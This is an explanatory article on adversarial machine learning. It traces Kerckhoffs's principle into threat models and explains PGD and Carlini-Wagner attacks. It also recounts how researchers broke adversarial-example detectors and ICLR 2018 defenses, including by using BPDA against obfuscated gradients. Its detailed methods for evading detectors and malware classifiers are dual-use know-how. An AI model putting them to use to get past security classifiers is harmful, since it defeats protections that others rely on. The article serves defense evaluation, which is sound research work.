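# Attackers who know the defense: Kerckhoffs's principle in adversarial machine learning

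## Kerckhoffs's principle and what an attacker is assumed to know

Kerckhoffs's principle is the rule in cryptography that a cipher must stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make learned models fail and how to stop them. A defense, in this field, is any change to a model or its surroundings intended to stop such attacks. Researchers adopted a modified form of Kerckhoffs's principle, under which a defense must hold up against an attacker who knows how it works, and its designers must test it against such an attacker before claiming that it does.

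### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a file, to one of a fixed set of classes. An adversarial example is an input altered, usually slightly, to make the model misclassify it. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field's history, traces the idea to 2004, when researchers got spam past linear filters by changing a few well-chosen words while keeping the message readable. The subject drew much wider attention from 2014, after other researchers had fooled deep neural networks by changing images in ways people could not see.

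Testing a defense requires putting a number on "slightly". *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses, gives the usual form. An altered version $x'$ of an input $x$ counts only if $D(x, x') \le \epsilon$, where $D$ measures the distance between them and $\epsilon$ is the attacker's budget. For images, the common choice of $D$ is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. A budget of 8/255 means that no value may change by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A picture of a dog still shows a dog after a change that small, so the correct answer stays the same and a different answer from the model is an error. With a budget of half the full scale, the attacker could turn every picture into the same solid grey, and no classifier could do better than guess.

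The bound is a convention, and Carlini and colleagues concede that it matches real threats poorly. They defend it by arguing that a model that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too. Other domains need other limits. A malware writer, for example, can change a program a great deal as long as it still does its damage.

Finding the right small change is an optimization problem, and the standard tool for it is projected gradient descent. Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, written $\theta$, so as to make a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ small; the loss is a number that grows as the model's answer for $x$ gets further from the correct label $y$. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input so as to make the same loss large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*,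 use this update rule:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the altered image after $t$ steps. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry for each pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased. The function $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each entry, so every value moves up or down by the same step size $\alpha$, or stays the same where the gradient is zero. $S$ is the set of permitted changes to the original image $x$, and $x+S$ is the set of permitted images. The projection $\Pi$ replaces any image outside this set with the nearest one inside it. Suppose the budget is 8, the step size is 2 and a pixel starts at 100. If the pixel's gradient entry stays positive, its value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The next step would take it to 110, and the projection returns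 it to 108.

The fast gradient sign method is a simpler version that takes a single step of size $\epsilon$. Repeating small steps works better, and so does starting from several random points within the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, so they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture concerns the loss the attacker uses, which accounts for a filter or detector around the model only if the attacker knows about it and includes it.

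### "The enemy knows the system"

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, published *La cryptographie militaire* in a French military journal. The article set out six requirements for a cipher that an army's commanders could use among themselves for an unlimited time. The second was that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without inconvenience. This applied to the material part of the system, meaning the tables, codebooks and mechanical devices needed to use it, and not to the key. Kerckhoffs wrote that even if no clerk is suspected of treason, a secret held by many people is at risk in every engagement in which one of them takes part. An army that depended on such a secret had to restrict the cipher to its commanders in chief.

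The key remained secret, and the third requirement was that correspondents could change it at will. Kerckhoffs thought the ability to change the key essential but warned against relying on it during a long campaign. In the encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) reads the second and third requirements together as a general lesson that every secret is a place where a system can break, so a designer should keep secrets few and easy to replace.

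Claude Shannon gave the principle its short form in his 1949 paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, where he assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used". He modeled a cipher as a family of transformations, one for each key. The enemy knows the whole family and the probability of each key, but not which key the sender chose. Shannon introduced the assumption to make the problem tractable, and he anticipated the objection that it is unrealistic because codebreakers often do not know which cipher they face.

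Shannon gave two answers. The first was that uncertainty about the type of cipher can count as part of the key. If a message might come from any of three types, the codebreaker treats the type as the first piece of the key and assigns each type a probability. Hiding the design therefore adds little security, because it gives the codebreaker three cases to consider instead of one, while a simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, already has 26! keys, or about $4 \times 10^{26}$. The second was that the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because the designer must expect the enemy to find out the system eventually.

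Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied Kerckhoffs's principle to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). One of the paper's eight design principles for protecting stored information is open design, which holds that a mechanism should depend on the possession of keys or passwords and not on attackers' ignorance of how it works. Saltzer and Schroeder argued, much as Kerckhoffs had, that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret. They also argued that separating the keys from the mechanism lets many people examine the mechanism without endangering it, and lets a skeptical user check that it is good enough for the purpose.

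They also noted that people accustomed to military security generally accepted that a mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance, but that some of them would still keep its design secret, because secrecy makes breaking in harder and especially raises the risk of detection. This is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle, which is about what a designer should assume when judging whether a system is secure. A designer who has made that assumption may still decline to publish the design.

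### From ciphers to classifiers

The same idea entered machine learning through research on malware detection. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) studied classifiers that sort PDF files into harmless and malicious. They drew on security engineering and cryptography to argue that designers should look for weaknesses before attackers do, by simulating attackers with increasing knowledge and power. They described each simulated attacker by its goal, knowledge and capabilities. Later authors call such a description a threat model, meaning the stated assumptions about the attacker under which a defense is claimed to work.

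Their paper describes two attackers. One has perfect knowledge, which means knowing the features the classifier uses to represent a file, the type of classifier and the trained model itself. The other has limited knowledge and knows the features and the type of classifier, but not the trained model or its training data. This second attacker collects similar data, trains a substitute classifier and attacks the substitute, expecting the altered file to get past the original classifier too. Adversarial examples tend to carry over from one model to another, which researchers call transfer. Both attackers alter the file by following the gradient step by step, projecting it back whenever the changes exceed the permitted distance.

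Attackers of this kind could add content to a PDF but not safely remove any. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a later survey, reports that they could still evade a linear classifier by adding fewer than ten keywords. The survey also notes, as a limitation of the original experiments, that Biggio and colleagues changed the numbers that represent a file but did not build working malicious PDFs from them.

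In this setting the classifier is itself the security mechanism, so someone who knows the trained malware detector knows the whole defense. Biggio and Roli, generalizing the scheme, list four things an attacker may know: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. Their list also has no separate entry for a defense. This omission began to matter once researchers added protections to ordinary image classifiers.

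In 2019, Carlini and colleagues invoked Kerckhoffs in writing that the guiding principle of a threat model is that the attacker has "complete knowledge of the inner workings of the defense". They consider it unreasonable to assume that a defense algorithm will stay secret, even when the attacker cannot see the model. A defender may still keep something small secret, such as fresh random numbers for each input, if it meets conditions like those for a cryptographic key.

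Beyond concerns about theft and fraud, some people study attacks to learn how a model behaves in the worst case, even if nobody means it harm. The analogy with ciphers is weaker here. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion times. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing it fail, whereas an opponent who searches for the failure may find it. In worst-case testing, the informed attacker is a way of searching for failures, and it does not matter whether such a person exists. Whether real attackers know the defenses they face is disputed, but the answer matters only for defenses meant to provide security.

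### Knowledge of the model and knowledge of the defense

Suppose an image classifier has a detector in front of it that rejects suspicious inputs. An attacker who has the classifier's weights but doesn't know about the detector can use projected gradient descent to find an image that the classifier mislabels, but the detector may well catch it. An attacker who also has the detector's weights can add its score to the loss and search for an image that gets past both. Both attackers know the same things about the classifier, but testing the defense against the first doesn't show how the second would fare. It therefore helps to list what an attacker knows about the classifier separately from what they know about the defense.

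| Attacker | Knows of the model | Knows of the defense | Broader label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query access only | Its outputs for inputs of the attacker's choice | Anything from nothing to the full design | Black-box |
| Zero-knowledge | Architecture and weights | Nothing, not even that it exists | Grey-box, though some authors write "white-box" |
| Limited-knowledge | Architecture and weights | Its type and how its makers trained it, but not its parameters | Grey-box |
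| Perfect-knowledge | Architecture and weights | Everything except a legitimate key | White-box |

Papers use these names differently. Biggio and Roli use "zero-knowledge" as a synonym for black-box, meaning that the attacker lacks the model and can only query it. Carlini and colleagues use it for an attacker who is unaware of the defense. They credit the term to the 2013 paper on PDF files, although that paper's two scenarios are perfect and limited knowledge of the classifier. They see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense. They consider resistance to such an attacker a bare minimum and no sign that a defense will survive a stronger one.

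The ambiguity of "white-box" does more damage, because the word sounds like a guarantee. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* uses it for access to the target model, including its trained parameters. Biggio and Roli write that the white-box attacker knows everything about the targeted system, which they spell out as their four components of a classifier. Carlini and colleagues use the word in both senses within a few paragraphs. When describing what other papers typically assume, they explain it as complete knowledge of the model and its parameters, but they define a white-box evaluation for their own purposes as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the underlying system. The two definitions agree for a bare classifier but differ for one with a detector, a filter or a randomizing layer. A paper can then report in good faith that such a defense withstood white-box attacks when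 nobody who knew about the defense had ever attacked it.

A good test also requires the attacker to use what they know. An adaptive attack is one the attacker designs after the defense is fixed, using their knowledge of it and limited only by the threat model. A static attack is one the tester chooses without regard to the defense. A researcher who has every weight of a new defense but runs projected gradient descent with the default settings is still carrying out a static attack, despite having perfect knowledge. Carlini and colleagues explain that this is not enough because earlier researchers tuned the existing attacks against existing defenses, so a new defense may defeat them by accident. They advise authors to start by asking what attack could defeat the defense, to give the attack access to the whole defense from end to end, and to rewrite the loss function where the defense requires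 it.

The threat model also limits the attacker. If a defense is claimed to be robust to changes of at most 1.5 in the $\ell_2$ norm (ordinary Euclidean distance), a successful attack with larger changes may be worth knowing about, but it does not refute the claim. Any attack within the stated limits is fair. Carlini and colleagues add that few realistic threat models would let an attacker compute 100 steps of gradient descent but forbid 1,000.

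### Robust accuracy as an upper bound

Worst-case robustness has an exact definition. Carlini and colleagues write it as an expected loss, in which the attacker picks the worst permitted alteration of each input:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' :\, D(x,x') \le \epsilon} L(f(x'), y)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the model together with any defense, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs $x$ with correct labels $y$. If the loss simply counts errors, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then subtracting this average from 1 gives the robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack:

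$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{x' :\, D(x,x') \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = y]\right]$$

The bracket $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong. An input therefore counts toward robust accuracy only if the model is right on every permitted alteration of it.

Nobody can check every alteration. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers. With a budget of eight steps up or down, each number can take up to 17 values, which allows up to $17^{3072}$ images, or roughly $10^{3780}$. What a tester can do is run an attack $a$, which returns a single permitted image $a(x)$ for each input. Since $a(x)$ is one of the candidates over which the minimum runs, it follows that

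$$\mathbf{1}[f(a(x)) = y] \;\ge\; \min_{x' :\, D(x,x') \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = y]$$

for every input, and the same inequality holds for the averages. The accuracy that a tester measures under any attack is at least as high as the true robust accuracy on the same inputs. In other words it is an upper bound, and a better attack can only lower it. Mądry and colleagues, who trained a network on adversarial examples to make it more robust, reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks in their tests. That figure means that their attacks broke the remaining 54% (which includes any images the network gets wrong without an attack). It does not establish that the 46% are safe.

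Biggio and Roli write that a perfect-knowledge evaluation gives an upper bound on the damage an attacker can do. This is correct if the attacker in the evaluation finds the worst permitted alteration. Otherwise, the evaluation gives only a lower bound on the worst-case damage.

The same reasoning determines how to combine several attacks. Suppose a model classifies 100 images correctly. Attack A breaks 30 of them and attack B breaks 40, including 10 that A also breaks, so 40 images survive both. Someone who reports the attacks separately will get 70% accuracy under A and 60% under B, and may take the lower figure as the result. But an attacker with access to the model can try both attacks on each image and keep whichever works, so the robust accuracy against the two is 40%. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting image by image for this reason, though they remark that in practice the strongest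 single attack often comes close to the combined figure. The combined figure is still only an upper bound, since a third attack that broke five of the surviving images would lower it to 35%.

The definition also provides ways to check the attack itself, because it compares sets of permitted alterations. A larger budget permits every change a smaller one does, so the success rate of a sound attack cannot fall as the budget grows, and it should reach 100% when the size of the change is unlimited. An attacker with the weights can also do anything an attacker without them can, so if a black-box attack succeeds where projected gradient descent fails, the gradient attack is flawed. Carlini and colleagues treat that pattern as strong evidence that the defense has made the gradients less useful without removing the adversarial examples.

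Passing these checks still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, not a guarantee. Saltzer and Schroeder had already argued that secure systems are hard to build because the requirement is negative: the system must prevent all unauthorized actions. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal in the same sense, since the defender has to show that no attack works. Only a mathematical proof can do that, by bounding robust accuracy from below. Such proofs existed by 2019, but mostly for networks designed with a proof in mind, and the robustness they certified was often far smaller than the estimates for the best unproven defenses. They also covered only the particular inputs that someone had checked, and did not establish how the model would treat new ones.

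## Ten detectors of adversarial images, re-tested in 2017

By 2017, most attempts to make neural networks classify adversarial examples correctly had failed. Several research groups turned to detecting the examples instead, so that a system could reject a suspicious image or ask a person to look at it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested the ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers on this approach and concluded that none could withstand an attacker who knew how it worked.

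They tested the schemes on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They could not get the original code for seven of the schemes, even after contacting the authors, so they rebuilt those.

### What the designers had tested

Most of the designers had relied on existing attacks. The most common were the fast gradient sign method and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which alters a few pixels at a time, choosing those that most increase the score of a wrong class. For example, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, trained a detector on examples from four known attacks and tested it on the same four. Three of the papers also considered an attacker who responds to the detector.

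Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, trained a separate network to tell clean images from adversarial ones and reported over 99% accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number photographs. They then applied the fast gradient method to the detector itself to try to disguise images that were already adversarial, but the detector still caught all of them. They also reported that a detector trained on changes of size 0.03 caught only 0.3% of images with changes of size 0.01.

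Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, used the classifier itself as the detector. They retrained it with an extra class for adversarial examples, then attacked the retrained network with full access to its weights. On MNIST, it flagged more than 99% of the fast-gradient examples with changes of 0.2 or more, and 84% of those from the saliency map attack, which they had steered away from the extra class. They conceded in a footnote that attacks based on optimization had since beaten the approach, though these need more computation. Their threat model limits only the size of the changes, however, so it still allows such attacks.

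Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) came closest to a purpose-built attack in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*. Their detector takes the classifier's inner-layer activations as input, and their "dynamic adversary" has the gradients of both networks. At each step it moves every pixel by a weighted sum of two signs, one for the direction that misleads the classifier and one for the direction that makes the detector less likely to flag the image. They then trained the detector against this attacker. They argued that access to the detector is a stronger assumption than access to the classifier, because a system often has to show users the classifier's answer but can hide the detector's output.

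### Three attackers and the order of the tests

Carlini and Wagner began with a zero-knowledge attacker, who runs a strong attack on the unprotected classifier without knowing about the detector. A detector that misses the resulting images also fails against attackers who know about it, since they can submit the same images. If the detector caught the images, Carlini and Wagner next tried a perfect-knowledge attack, in which the attacker has the detector's parameters and tries to fool the classifier and the detector at once.

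The limited-knowledge attacker, who lacks the detector's parameters, is tested last. This attacker knows strictly less than the fully informed one and will fail wherever the best possible attack with full knowledge fails. A failed attempt may just be a poor attempt, though, as happened once in the study. The limited-knowledge test is therefore worth running only when the unaware attacker has failed and the informed one has succeeded. It then measures how much keeping the parameters secret helps the defense.

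### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Every test used an attack that Carlini and Wagner had introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Projected gradient descent fixes a budget and searches for the worst image within it. The Carlini–Wagner attack instead fixes a wrong answer $t$ and searches for the nearest image that produces it:

$$\text{minimize}\quad \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(x')$$

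The first term is the squared Euclidean distance from the original image. The second is a penalty that falls as the network moves toward the answer $t$:

$$\ell(x') = \max\left(\max\{Z(x')_i : i \ne t\} - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

The $Z(x')_i$ are the logits, the raw scores that a network computes for each class before the softmax function converts them to probabilities. If the leading class has a logit of 9 and the target has 4, the penalty is 5. It reaches 0 when the two are level and turns negative once the target leads. The penalty stops falling when the target's lead reaches the constant $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0$, extending a bare lead does not lower the penalty, so the attack then only reduces the distance from the original. A larger $\kappa$ produces examples that lie further from the original but that the network misclassifies by a wider margin, which also helps them transfer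 to other networks.

The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms, and the attack chooses $c$ by binary search. On MNIST, attacks with $c$ below 0.1 rarely succeeded. Attacks with $c$ above 1 always succeeded, but they changed the images more than necessary.

The best $c$ is roughly the inverse of the size of the penalty's gradient, so one value can serve for the whole search only if that size stays fairly steady. This is why the penalty uses logits. In a two-class network where the target trails by 20 logits, the target's probability is about $2\times10^{-9}$, and its rate of change with respect to the gap is about the same size. When the two classes are level, the rate is 0.25, about a hundred million times higher. If the penalty were based on probability, a $c$ large enough to start the search would make the penalty overwhelm the distance term by the end. If the penalty is the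 logit gap, its rate of change with respect to the gap is 1 throughout.

Because the attack minimizes distance, Carlini and Wagner usually report distortion, the mean distance of the successful examples from the originals, rather than robust accuracy at a fixed budget. An effective defense should increase distortion. Like measured robust accuracy, measured distortion is an upper bound, because a better attack might find an adversarial example closer to the original.

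### From 98% detection to none

Carlini and Wagner trained the Grosse and Gong detectors on examples from their own attack, which prepared both schemes better than the original papers had. On MNIST digits, both schemes passed the first test, in which Carlini and Wagner attacked the unprotected classifier on test images the detectors had not seen. The Grosse network flagged 98.5% of the resulting adversarial examples and classified half of the rest correctly. The Gong detector caught 98%.

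On CIFAR-10 they did much worse, rejecting 40% of ordinary photographs to catch 70% of the adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner write that neither paper had claimed robustness on CIFAR-10, although Gong and colleagues had reported at least 99% accuracy on it against the fast gradient method.

The informed attack on the Grosse network uses the same penalty formula, with the extra class added to its inner maximum. An image that scores highest for the target class therefore also avoids the extra class. The attack succeeded every time. Mean distortion rose 10%, from 2.05 without the defense to 2.26 with it. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, this raises the change per pixel from about 7% to about 8% of the range from black to white. Grosse and colleagues also had complete access to their defended network when they attacked it, but their attack was too weak.

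The Gong detector is a separate network, so the attacker first has to merge the two. Write $Z_F$ for the logits of the classifier, which has $N$ classes, and $Z_D$ for the detector's output, which is positive when it flags an image. Carlini and Wagner define a combined network $G$ with $N+1$ classes. Each ordinary class keeps the logit that the classifier gives it, and the extra class, which stands for "adversarial", gets the score

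$$G_{N+1}(x) = m(x)\,\bigl(1 + Z_D(x)\bigr)$$

where $m(x)$ is the largest of the classifier's logits for the image $x$.

Suppose the classifier's largest logit is 12. If the detector's output is 0.5, the extra class scores 18, the highest score, so $G$ labels the image adversarial. If the output is −0.25, the extra class scores only 9, so $G$ keeps the classifier's label. This works whenever the largest logit is positive. So if $G$ assigns an image to an ordinary class $t$, the classifier labels it $t$ and the detector accepts it. The attacker replaces $Z$ with $G$ in the penalty and runs the attack as before.

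Other formulas would give the same highest-scoring class, but this one also keeps the extra class on the same scale as the classifier's logits. It does this by multiplying the largest of them by a number computed from the detector's logit. The combined function is mostly linear, and a single value of $c$ can balance it against the distance. The attack again succeeded every time, with a mean distortion of 2.31, 13% more than without the detector. On CIFAR-10, the two schemes increased the distortion by less than 5%.

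One of the two Feinman schemes runs each image through the network about 30 times, switching off a random selection of units each time (dropout), and flags the image if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first built a $G$ for it in the same way, with the measured variation in place of $Z_D$, but the detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. They attributed the failure to computing the variation from probabilities, which left the penalty so badly scaled that no value of $c$ suited it.

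They then gave up on a combined function and instead drew several copies of the network, each with its random choices frozen, and added up the logit penalties of all the copies. An image that makes every copy answer $t$ will probably get the same answer under a fresh random draw. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they could have reported that the detector held up fairly well against an attacker with perfect knowledge.

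### What hiding the parameters is worth

To simulate the limited-knowledge attacker, Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training set in half and trained a Grosse network on each half. They attacked the first network with full access to it and submitted the resulting images to the second. The images fooled it 98% of the time, at a mean distortion of 5.3.

That is more than twice the 2.26 that sufficed when the attacker had the weights, but almost all of the increase comes from hiding the weights, which makes any network harder to attack. The same procedure with two unprotected networks also succeeded 98% of the time, at a distortion of 5.1, so the detector accounts for only 4%. The Gong scheme gave the same result.

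The attack on Metzen and colleagues' detector more directly tests their remark about keeping its output internal, because the attacker had the classifier and lacked only the detector. Even low-confidence examples made against a substitute detector got past the real one 84% of the time. A higher $\kappa$ raised the rate to 98% and increased distortion by 28%.

Two of these detectors trained in the same way on similar data are so alike that an attacker can develop an attack against one and use it to evade the other. Hiding a detector's parameters therefore doesn't protect it the way hiding a cipher's key protects a message, since a different key will not decrypt the message. The experiments assume that the attacker knows the training method and has data of similar size and quality. They don't measure how much it would help to hide the method and data too.

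### The other eight detectors

Hendrycks and Gimpel, Bhagoji and colleagues, and Li and Li, who wrote the remaining three of the seven papers, all used principal components. These are the directions in which a collection of images varies, ranked by how much it varies along each. Li and Li also proposed blurring the image before classifying it. The table gives the results for the eight schemes other than the Grosse and Gong networks.

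| Detector | What it relies on | Unaware attacker | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metzen and colleagues | Inner layers of the classifier | Catches 81% but rejects 28% of clean images | Distortion rises from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | Principal components of the image | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Evaded by changing only the leading components |
| Bhagoji and colleagues | A classifier that sees only the leading components | Not reported | Less robust than an ordinary convolutional network with no defense (MNIST) |
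| Li and Li, components | Principal components of inner layers | First stage catches 62% but rejects 37% of clean images (MNIST) | Not reported |
| Li and Li, blur | Average over each 3×3 block of pixels | Corrects 80% of low-confidence examples | No increase in distortion |
| Grosse and colleagues, statistical test | Differences between whole sets of images | Misses sets of 100 (MNIST) and 10,000 (CIFAR-10) | Not reported |
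| Feinman and colleagues, density | How typical the last hidden layer's output is of its class | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Distortion rises from 2.05 to 3.81 (MNIST) |
| Feinman and colleagues, dropout | Variation in the answers under random dropout | Catches 75% (MNIST) and 95% (CIFAR-10) | Distortion rises from 2.05 to 3.68 (MNIST) and fivefold, to 1.1 (CIFAR-10) |

Carlini and Wagner report no informed attack on two of the schemes. None was needed, because both had already failed an earlier test against an attacker who was not trying to evade them.

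The Metzen result should be treated with some caution. Carlini and Wagner found this detector very hard to train, and the 81% comes from the best version they managed, which caught 99% of examples from simpler attacks. They describe training it in the ordinary way and do not report testing a version hardened against the dynamic adversary.

Carlini and Wagner found that six of the ten schemes were significantly less effective than believed, even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was in use. Against an attacker who knew the defense, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. Dropout was the only defense they did not consider completely broken. It forces even an informed attacker to make images that work whichever units the network randomly drops, which is about as hard as attacking a network whose weights are hidden. The altered CIFAR-10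 photographs still looked unchanged to a person.

Carlini and Wagner traced one of the detection signals to a quirk of the MNIST dataset, although several of the designers had believed they were measuring something intrinsic to adversarial examples. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found that adversarial digits make unusual use of the last principal components. This difference comes from the border of the image, where the pixels of a genuine digit are almost always exactly zero and standard attacks leave small positive values. An attacker who knows this can leave the border unchanged.

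Grosse and colleagues argued more generally that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the training data, because otherwise the classifier would get them right. A statistical test should therefore be able to tell the two apart. Their test needed only 50 images to detect the fast gradient method, but 10,000 were not enough to detect the stronger attack. The argument shows at most that a difference exists, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledged that finding it might take an infinite number of images. On CIFAR-10, the density scheme got the difference backwards in 80% of cases, rating the adversarial image as more typical than the photograph it came from.

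### The warning against citing the first test alone

The study used the zero-knowledge test to eliminate weak detectors with little effort. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues wrote that he and Wagner had included it only to show that some defenses failed even against such a weak attacker. They regretted not saying so explicitly and discouraged citing the study in support of the zero-knowledge threat model. Two schemes reached 98% detection on MNIST in this test, but an informed attacker beat both every time. A designer who cited the study to justify running only the zero-knowledge test could have published after seeing the 98% result.

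The three levels of knowledge stayed in use. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021), a review with experiments on eight detectors, lists them as degrees of knowledge about the detector, separate from knowledge about the classifier. It defines a white-box attack by knowledge of the classifier alone, so the term remained ambiguous about whether the attacker also knows the detector.

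## Nine white-box defenses accepted at ICLR 2018

By early 2018, researchers routinely tested new defenses against strong attacks such as projected gradient descent, and several defenses seemed to withstand them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested the defenses accepted that year by the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. In their talk on the paper, they counted thirteen defense papers. They set aside those with mathematical proofs and one that claimed robustness only against black-box attackers. They took the remaining nine to claim white-box robustness, meaning robustness against an attacker who knows the network's weights and the whole defense, including the probabilities behind any random choices but not the outcomes.

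They found that seven of the nine owed their apparent robustness to obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defense made gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training, in which developers train a network on adversarial examples, and the attacks did not push either below the accuracy its authors had claimed. (An early version of the paper covers only eight of the nine.)

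### The defenses and the results

Five of the seven defenses that failed change the image before the classifier sees it. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman and colleagues, 2018) replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that works like the column in a thermometer. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tried several changes, including JPEG compression, dropping random pixels and filling them in again (total variance minimization), and rebuilding the image from patches of clean photographs (quilting). In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) resized each image by a random amount and placed it at a random position inside a slightly larger frame. PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, and Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues, both replace each input with a similar but more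 typical image, using a generative model, which is trained to produce images like those in its training data.

Of the other two defenses, one switched off units inside the network at random (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018, *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*). The other, by Ma and colleagues, scored each image by its local intrinsic dimensionality, which is computed from the image's distances to its nearest neighbors and tended to be higher for adversarial images.

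The table compares the attacker each paper described with the attack its authors ran. The entries for the Dhillon, Ma, Na, Samangouei and Song papers follow the account by Athalye and colleagues, including their reading of the threat model. The CIFAR-10 figures are for changes of up to 0.031 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, unless the table gives another limit.

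| Defense | Attacker described | Attack its authors ran | Accuracy reported | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | White-box | Gradient attack rewritten for the encoded input | 79% (CIFAR-10) | 30% |
| Thermometer encoding alone | White-box | The same | 50% (CIFAR-10) | 0% |
| Guo and colleagues, transformations | Knows the network but not the transformation | Four standard attacks on the network alone | Over 60% (ImageNet, smallest budget) | 0% |
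| Xie and colleagues, resizing and padding | Knows the design but not the random draw | Standard attacks on 1 or 21 fixed patterns | 32.8% at worst for one network, Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | White-box | One gradient step | About 83% on clean images (CIFAR-10) | 0.1% |
| PixelDefend | White-box | None through the cleaning step | 46% (CIFAR-10) | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | White-box | Carlini–Wagner attack through the whole cleaning loop | Attack fooled under 5% to 30%, depending on the model (MNIST) | 55% |
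| Ma and colleagues, detector | Knows the detector | Carlini–Wagner attack with a term for the detector's score | Attack never succeeded | 5% (CIFAR-10) |
| Adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues | White-box | Projected gradient descent with restarts | 46% (CIFAR-10) | 47% |
| Adversarial training, Na and colleagues | White-box | Carlini–Wagner attack | 16% at a budget of 0.015 | Not lowered |

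Although the tests were weak, Athalye and colleagues said in their talk that the authors had made a serious effort, and estimated that most of the papers devoted about half their length to evaluation.

### How a defense hides its gradients

An attacker who follows gradients needs to know which way to change each pixel. Goodfellow and Papernot, in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, describe a way to hide this information. Suppose a classifier reports "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". A slight change to the image changes the percentages slightly, and the gradient shows which changes raise the percentage for "cat". If the classifier reports only "airplane", a slight change has no effect on the output and the gradient is zero. The network still mistakes the same images for cats, though they are harder to find. The attacker can train a similar network that does have gradients,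 attack that one and rely on transfer. Goodfellow and Papernot call this flawed defense gradient masking.

Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from the way a defense is built, as distinct from masking that a network learns during training. They describe three kinds:

- Shattered gradients come from a step that has no derivative or a misleading one, such as rounding.
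- Stochastic gradients come from random choices. A gradient that an attacker computes for one set of choices may not suit the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from a computation that feeds its output back into itself many times. The gradient is then a product with one factor for each round. A hundred factors of 0.5 shrink it to about $10^{-30}$, and a hundred factors of 1.5 enlarge it to about $4\times10^{17}$.

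### A stand-in for the missing derivative

Software computes a network's gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the input through each layer to obtain the loss. The backward pass works from the loss back to the input, multiplying by each layer's derivative. Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to handle shattered gradients. BPDA keeps the forward pass as it is, but on the backward pass it replaces the derivative of the step that shatters the gradient with the derivative of a similar, smooth function.

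Take a defense that cleans an image with a step $g$ and then classifies the result with a network $f$. Write $z = g(x)$ for the cleaned image. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)), y) = J_g(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z L(f(z), y)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

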